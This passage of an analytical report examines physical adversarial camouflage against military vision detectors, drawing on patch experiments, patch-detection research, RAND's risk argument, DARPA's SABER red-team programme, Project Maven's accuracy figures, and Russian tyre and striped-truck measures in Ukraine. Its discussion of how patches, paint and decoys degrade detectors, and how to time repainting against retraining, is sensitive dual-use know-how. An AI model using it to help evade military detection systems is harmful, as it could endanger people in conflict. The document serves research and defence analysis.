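The team did not print a random pattern for comparison, which makes the weaker results hard to interpret. In their digital tests, random patterns on car roofs lowered objectness by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, just by covering part of the car. The printed patches lowered it by no more than that on the grey and white cars in the car park, so the computed pattern may have added nothing there. On the street, the printed roof patches lowered objectness far more than the digital random pattern did, and they also worked on moving cars.

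In digital tests of the street scene, the ground strips lowered objectness by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but outdoors the strips were less effective than the patch. Woo and Lee (2026) suggest in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that this is because a roof patch stays in the same position on the car, whereas small placement errors or a change of viewpoint alter how the strips line up with the car. Their outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, not from a second trial.

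Their digital tests, however, are new. Roof patches computed for the detector cut its mAP from 0.56 to 0.06. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 0.20, so most of the drop came from covering the roof.

Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating weather while computing the patch doesn't help the attacker. By their objectness measure, the simulation made the roof patch weaker, with a reduction of 54% instead of 73%. By mAP, it made the same patch slightly stronger, lowering mAP to 0.04 instead of 0.06. The ground strips showed the same pattern, so the conclusion depends on which measure matters more to the defender.

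Du and colleagues had an advantage that a military attacker would rarely have. They computed the street patches on 780 images of the same street from the same building, so they knew the height, angle and background in advance. The printed patches in the ARMOR tests, which cut an undefended detector's confidence to 0.01, probably benefited in the same way. Wang and colleagues followed the same set-up, with the same numbers of training and test images, so they probably used the same street, and the best outdoor results may come largely from one place.

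The APRICOT dataset covers more varied conditions. Braunegg and colleagues, at the US research organisation MITRE, printed 60 patches designed to make a detector report an object that is not there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photos of the patches in public places with their phones. The table shows how often the patches fooled the detector used to create them.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed |
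|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Much of the fall is due to patch size. The digital patches covered 5 to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones typically covered about 2%. Small patches rarely produced the intended object even in digital form. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than a tenth of the image, the digital ones did so 7% of the time and the photographed ones 15%. However, the photographed patches in this group produced a false object of any kind about half as often as the digital ones (41% against 80%), so printing and photography may also weaken a patch.

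### Scale models in place of vehicles

Outdoor trials are expensive, and Du and colleagues needed approval from the aviation authorities. Many researchers use model vehicles instead. The number of pixels an object spans is

pixels = f × L / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, L the object's length and d its distance. Dividing both L and d by 24 leaves the result unchanged, so a 1:24 model car photographed from 1.7 metres appears as large as a real one from 40 metres. But the short distance leaves out haze, turbulence and the movement of an aircraft, which generally favours the attacker.

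In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, US Army engineers Yu and Chopra altered the appearance of plastic 1:35 replicas of the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, then photographed them with a smartphone. The changes degraded the performance of a neural network trained to recognise the vehicles. The engineers call the work an initial foray. It supports the claim that a network can be sensitive to a vehicle's outward appearance, but it doesn't establish that a computed pattern would hide a real Bradley from a drone.

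Results from later tests on model cars differ sharply. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) covers the car's surface with a computed pattern rather than adding a patch. Its physical test used a projector and printed model cars 18 centimetres long. The detector missed every car, but there were too few images to calculate a reliable average precision. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also uses model cars, at 1:24 scale, for what it calls real-world tests.

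Shrestha and colleagues put printed patches on die-cast models and did not fool the recognition model once. They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. With no successes in n attempts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 13.3% for 21 attempts. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the physical test was too small to contradict it.

Their simulation is more informative about detectors. It compared each computed patch with an ordinary printed design of the same size. RetinaNet, which the attacker knew fully, missed 5.1% of the vehicles with the printable patch and 3.4% with the ordinary design. Across the four detectors, the computed pattern raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. But one of the models that label every pixel failed on 77% of vehicles with the printable patch, compared with 17% with the ordinary design.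 These results come from only three test vehicles, all civilian. They suggest that realistic limits on colour, size and detail can remove most of a patch's effect on a detector, but not on every kind of vision model.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found a similar trade-off in synthetic aerial images. Unrestricted surface patterns hid vehicles well, but patterns that would be practical to apply were less effective. Combining a practical pattern with a change to the vehicle's shape restored much of the effect. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing with computed patterns meant to blend into the surroundings and evade detectors on drones, and reports that the clothing significantly reduced detection rates.

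### Detecting the patch itself

A pattern bold enough to work after printing and from a distance may also be easy to spot. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* at the research arm of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies. He laid ten published patches over satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches instead of the objects beneath them. The detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1.

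Van Etten then computed 24 new patches for drone images of buses, cars, trucks and vans. They lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained on ten of the patches, found the full set with an average score of 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the uncovered vehicles had been. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect.

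Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while the vehicle detector's score fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects that these two patches differed too much from the ten training patches. Adding similar patterns to the training set might fix this, but an opponent could then switch to another style.

Braunegg and colleagues found that a patch detector can be trained without examples of the enemy's patterns. They trained one on photographs with digital patches pasted in, and it reached an average precision of 0.94 on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches. Training with squares and circles of random noise instead of computed patches gave the same average precision. The detector had apparently learned to find patches by their shape, colour and strong texture, and it also raised false alarms on colourful, highly textured objects. Someone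 with a copy of the detector could probably design a patch to evade it.

Van Etten's patches were all digital overlays, and most were partly transparent, which is hard to achieve with paint or paper. Printed patches might be easier or harder to detect. Still, a defender can run a patch detector alongside the vehicle detector with moderate extra computation, and a detected patch shows roughly where to look even if the vehicle detector finds nothing. The enemy could respond by scattering patches over empty ground.

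### RAND's risk argument

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. They argue that an opponent needs detailed knowledge of the model, cannot easily deliver the attack and often has cheaper ways to achieve the same end. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspect that researchers had picked favourable examples. The conclusion does not cover decoys, which the team left for future work.

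Part of the RAND report's argument is that a patch that works on 99% of video frames still allows one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. According to a note in the report, this figure assumes 30 frames a second and errors that are independent from frame to frame. Neighbouring frames are too similar for the second assumption to hold.

Suppose instead that the outcome can change only once every two seconds, when the angle or light has changed enough, and that the patch still works 99% of the time.

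| | Each frame independent | Outcome fixed for two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a detection | 1% | 1% |
| Average wait for a detection | 3.3 seconds | About 200 seconds |
| Distance driven in that time at 36 km/h | 33 metres | 2 kilometres |
| Chance of no detection in a minute | About 1 in 70 million | 74% |

The two-second figure is only an illustration, but the outdoor data support the general point. Du and colleagues recorded almost 5,800 frames with patches, but of only three cars, and the results varied widely between them. In the car park, the patches lowered the blue car's objectness score by 79% and the white car's by 25%. Shrestha and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by vehicle because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. In the extreme case, a 99% attack success rate could mean that the detector always finds one vehicle in a hundred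 and never finds the other 99.

A circling drone or a turning vehicle soon changes the view, which makes the attack harder. The assumed 99% is also generous, as neither RAND's patches nor Du and colleagues' came close to it in all conditions. The failure above 100 feet therefore supports RAND's conclusion better than the 3.3-second calculation does.

Whether a patch works depends partly on the aircraft. Zhang and colleagues had high-flying surveillance in mind, with an example at 25,000 feet. A small drone that flies low, or dives at its target, may come close enough for a patch to work, but by then it may already have found the vehicle from further away.

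### The US programmes, GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded work on both defence and attack. Its earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), produced shared tools for testing defences, along with the APRICOT photographs.

These tools do not show how a complete military system would cope. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with full control of the data and access to the model. DARPA's *SABER*, an undated programme page, says such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The statement concerns practical demonstrations of attacks on AI, so it does not rule out improvised wartime measures, such as the stripes on some Russian trucks.

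SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to fill this gap. It is building a red team to play the enemy and find weaknesses in autonomous ground vehicles and drones by attacking them in field exercises. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testers had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the model's training process.

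The programme has four stages over two years:

1. Four months of planning.
2. Nine months on ground vehicles, with four exercises.
3. Nine months of similar exercises on drones.
4. A closing stage to write up lessons and tactics.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise lasts at least seven days. The red team receives different amounts of information about the target, from full access to the model to almost none, so the exercises can measure how much secrecy protects a model in the field. RAND could measure this only on small everyday photographs. The attackers may combine printed patches with poisoned training data, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the result affects the AI. They also have to consider several sensors at once, because the drones are likely to carry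 ordinary and thermal cameras, and the ground vehicles may add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

DARPA will judge the red team partly by its effect on the decisions of a person supervising the system. This reflects military outcomes more closely than a fall in mAP does, because an attack that halves a detector's score may change nothing if the operator notices it. The exercises also vary how conspicuous the attacks are. The programme does not cover improving the target systems, but the red team will share its findings with the people who run them.

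One contractor is Kitware, which develops the NRTK image-testing software. Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Its team includes Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems. Bastian listed US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's office for operational testing among the programme's government partners.

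In March 2025, DARPA expected to start the programme in early November. On that schedule, the ground-vehicle exercises would end around December 2026 and the drone exercises around September 2027, but Kitware's contract announcement came six months after the planned start. Outsiders may learn little from the completed exercises because participants need a security clearance of Secret or higher and DARPA must approve any publication.

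## Observations from deployed systems and the war in Ukraine

The public evidence on vision models in military use consists of a few accuracy figures, officials' remarks and photographs. The worst published failures occurred in unfamiliar surroundings or at unfamiliar camera angles, without any attack computed by an opponent. Opponents have also changed how their equipment looks. Russia laid car tyres on bombers in 2023 and painted stripes on trucks in 2026. Accounts of both measures include expert opinion on their expected effect on vision models, but no counts of drones or missiles that missed.

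### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven's first model went to the Middle East in December 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trials it was about 80% accurate, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. However, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review by Kraus (2026) of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

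Both figures could be right. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the model finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 44%. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early model was "picking up everything", which fits this pattern.

The analysts in Somalia also disliked how the model's marks flickered on and off, which happened because it judged each video frame separately. They soon stopped using it. The flicker gives some support to RAND's view that a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame will soon catch it in another. But flicker is most likely when the model's confidence is close to the detection threshold, and effective camouflage could push confidence well below that.

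Later figures come from The Wire China, which interviewed Manson, and from two summaries of Bloomberg's reporting: York's *NYT* (2024) and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

| Place or task | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use | Under half of detections correct | Kraus |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
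| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Identifying a tank | About 60% | York |
| Identifying a tank in snow | 30% | York |
| Identifying a tank, human analysts | 84% | York |

Manson reports for Bloomberg, so most of these figures probably come from one journalist's sources rather than independent ones. None of the accounts explains whether "accuracy" counts missed targets, false alarms or both. The two summaries also differ on the task, since York writes about identifying a tank and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to identifying objects in general.

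They agree, however, that the models did badly away from the deserts that dominated their training images. In the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the models failed to recognise tanks, or could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and they struggled in snow. This is distribution shift, and ordinary corruption training would probably have helped little, because simulated snow usually adds flakes to a picture without turning the desert background white.

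The companies that supplied the models improved them by retraining them on US satellite images of the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores then started to recover, but gave no final figure.

The comparison with human analysts leaves out how many images each can examine. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over an area and analysts have time to examine 5% of the images. At 84% accuracy, they find about four tanks. A model that scans every image at 60% accuracy finds 60, though people then have to sort these from the false alarms. Manson also reports that the Maven team struggled to judge its models because it had no baseline for human performance.

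The newest public figures measure scale instead of accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, and estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users. Maven combines many sources of intelligence, and the vision models are only one of them, so the number of strikes doesn't show how often the models were right. Better figures may exist in secret. Kraus notes that the project's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

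Manson's interviews also describe image corruption on US drone boats. The US military has collected a large set of images of Chinese ships to train models for these boats, and in a demonstration a model recognised a Chinese destroyer. But on boats with a single camera, one splash of sea spray on the lens could make the model lose track of a vessel. Training on images with simulated droplets might help when a droplet blurs the ship, but a second camera is the better remedy when the droplet covers it. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson adds that automatic target recognition on US autonomous drones had not been successful, partly because it was difficult to put the models onto many different drones.

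### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (December 2021) reported on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, had publicly described the test. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the developers first gave the model data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanted angle. They then switched to another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence implied 90% accuracy.

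Simpson was more worried by the model's confidence than by its errors. If a model reports 100 missiles with an average confidence of 0.9, its user expects about 90 to be real. In this case, only about 25 would have been real. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would have let most of the errors through, so the usual way of filtering out doubtful detections would have failed. A system that sends only low-confidence detections for a person to check would also have failed.

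The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak", so the published account doesn't show which change made the model perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data. Adding noise or blur to slanted views would not have shown the model what a missile looks like from above. Real pictures of an enemy's missiles from every angle are hard to get, so developers increasingly train on artificial images.

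This test of an experimental program involved no opponent. Simpson's account is still more credible than most official statements about military AI because it was embarrassing to the Air Force.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked several times. Some observers thought the tyres were improvised armour. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that they were meant to confuse missiles. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles and begun using a version of its own Neptune missile against targets on land. Storm Shadow uses an infrared camera to find its target in the last part of its flight, and the Neptune version reportedly does too. Seekers of this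 kind compare the camera image with a stored library of targets.

The War Zone treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that Russia put tyres on aircraft to confuse missile seekers. Moore said in September 2024 that when tyres cover an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was speaking about vision models in general and gave no figure, and the remark doesn't establish what Russia intended or whether any missile missed. A seeker that matches stored images also works differently from a detector trained on many examples, so tyres could fool one and not the other. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data officer, said more cautiously that the tyres were "presumably" there to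 defeat such systems.

Both officials told the story while making the case for software that would let soldiers retrain vision models themselves. This gave them a reason to choose an example in which a simple trick defeats a model that is slow to update, though the story may still be accurate.

Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels. A model could mistake these outlines for aircraft, and on the same airfield it could also miss a real aircraft that the tyres were meant to hide.

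### The striped trucks

Photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns began to circulate on social media in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The white paint, possibly with some black added, was applied over the usual dark green and covered most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres.

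The designs recall the dazzle paint that the British navy adopted in 1917, which broke up a ship's outline so that submarine commanders would misjudge its range and course. The stripes were probably meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find trucks on supply roads far behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* names the US-made Hornet, which Ukraine has used since spring 2026. Its onboard software can pick out possible targets before an operator confirms or changes them, so one person can supervise several drones.

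Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained that detectors learn to link shapes, textures, markings and colours with a type of vehicle. Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage, so the model learns that too. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that dazzle paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". Maven had the same problem in snow, but here the opponent caused it on purpose.

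#### Why the stripes are not an adversarial patch

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone computed the trucks' patterns against a detector. The designs are simple and copy an old idea meant to deceive human observers. Russia could in principle recover a detector from a downed drone and compute a pattern against it, but painting ordinary stripes doesn't require access to a detector.

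Stripes are therefore probably less effective than an optimised pattern against a known detector. They could still have some effect, since even random patterns on car roofs lowered a detector's scores in digital tests by Du and colleagues. The paint on the trucks also covers much more than the roof. Broad stripes remain visible from farther away than the fine detail of a computed patch. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, a stripe 30 centimetres wide spans about five pixels.

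Corruption training ought to do well against dazzle paint. Training on random patterns did little for detectors when an attacker recomputed a patch against them, but dazzle paint has not been tuned to any detector's weaknesses. A developer could paste many random stripes and swirls onto existing pictures of trucks and train on those before the enemy has painted anything. No test of this appears in the accounts of the trucks.

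#### Operators and thermal cameras

Paint that confuses a model can make a truck easier for a person to see. Newdick points out that the striped trucks are far more conspicuous than ordinary ones, so the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera. It would have to work while the drone is searching on its own. If the software doesn't mark the truck, a busy operator may never look at that part of the picture.

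How often this happens depends on how much of the search Ukraine has automated, which the accounts leave unclear. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defence technology, said a human always authorises a strike. According to an Economist article summarised by Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), remote operators still flew the drones in July. If people are watching the video throughout, the paint could do more harm than good.

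Thermal cameras limit the paint's effect further. Newdick notes that the patterns may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. The stripes might still show faintly, since dark paint warms more in sunlight than white paint, but they don't hide a hot engine or exhaust. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) said the result depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

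### Evidence on whether the paint worked

On 1 June, Newdick wrote that the effect of the stripes remained to be seen. Three days later, in *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple wrote that the patterns could potentially hide vehicles. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) has a more definite title but relies on the same comments by Humphreys about how such models work. None of these accounts compares losses of striped and ordinary trucks.

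Russia's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Swirls appeared soon after the stripes, which could mean that the stripes had failed, that they had worked well enough to develop further, or only that different units had different ideas. Paint is so cheap that an army might keep using it without evidence that it helps.

A fair comparison would need more data than either side is likely to release. Suppose drones destroy 20% of the ordinary trucks on a road in a month and the paint halves that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need records of about 200 trucks of each kind. Both groups would also have to use the same roads at the same times. If Russia painted the trucks that had the most dangerous routes, the paint could look useless even if it worked. Both armies keep their losses secret, and strike videos can't replace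 those records because they mostly show hits. Trials such as DARPA's SABER exercises could compare the same vehicle with and without paint, but the results would have to be made public.

Most people who comment on these measures have something to gain. Brave1 promotes Ukrainian defence technology, and its spokesperson said that developers were adapting to the new camouflage. Édouard Maurin, who took part in the fighting around Pokrovsk, founded a company that makes decoys. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) recommends deception aimed at the enemy's automated sensors as well as at commanders. Maurin discloses the company and calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin did observe a human reaction, when a fake radio call drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker.

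Maurin's best-documented example of decoys concerns radar. Russia sends its armed drones with unarmed decoys, which carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. By media estimates, the decoys have made up half of some swarms, and they cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. This example shows that decoys can waste an opponent's weapons, but it provides little evidence about vision models.

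### Repainting against retraining

Painted stripes on trucks should stop working once a detector has trained on enough pictures of them. Humphreys expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life", because the detector's owner can retrain it on thousands of images of painted vehicles. In RAND's simulation, retraining against a fixed radar reflector restored almost all of the lost performance, which suggests that recovery can be nearly complete when the disturbance stays the same. But Russia can change the paint, and the owner would then have to retrain the detector again.

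The result depends on which side is faster. The drones' owner has to do the following:

1. Notice that the detector is missing trucks.
2. Collect images of the new pattern.
3. Label them.
4. Retrain the detector and test it.
5. Get the new version approved and install it on the drones.

If all this takes R days and the opponent changes the pattern every T days, the detector is out of date R/T of the time, or always if R is larger than T.

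| Time to retrain and install | New pattern every 30 days | New pattern every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 1% |
| 7 days | 23% | 8% |
| 3 weeks | 70% | 23% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |

This oversimplifies by assuming that every new pattern defeats the detector and that retraining fully repairs it, but it explains why US officials care so much about speed. Moore warned that if the military needs six months to adapt to the tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Central Command said it wanted its own staff to be able to build a new vision model in seven days or less.

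Training can be fast. Manson told Bateman that companies retrained Maven's models overnight in the early days of the war in Ukraine. The other steps can take much longer. By Kraus's account, the US Army unit using Maven was not frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine until May 2022, about three months after the invasion. Collecting images can also be slow. A minute of video contains 1,800 frames, but they add little if they all show one truck from nearly the same angle. Thousands of useful images require many separate sightings, and a detector that misses the trucks won't help collect those images.

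Bureaucracy adds further delay. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain models as enemies adapt. Approval processes then freeze each model in the version that passed. The problem is worst in targeting, where a model may have to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90 and its labels have to be updated for new variants and camouflage. Pierson argues that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. The drop in Maven's accuracy in Ukraine casts doubt on the claim that the technology is mature, though quicker retraining would have shortened the drop.

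The side that paints its vehicles also faces delays. A ground crew can rearrange the tyres on a few bombers in a day, but repainting a truck fleet takes much longer. If an army has 1,000 trucks and paints 20 a day, a new pattern takes 50 days to reach all of them. The enemy can photograph the first trucks and train on the pictures while most of the others still carry the old pattern. Old patterns also remain in the detector's training set, so the army can't safely go back to them.

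Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the striped paint, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and every striped truck is Russian. The stripes would then be worse than no camouflage. Such a detector could still miss a new design, as Van Etten's patch detector sometimes did. Russia could also paint stripes on wrecks or plywood to draw the drones away.
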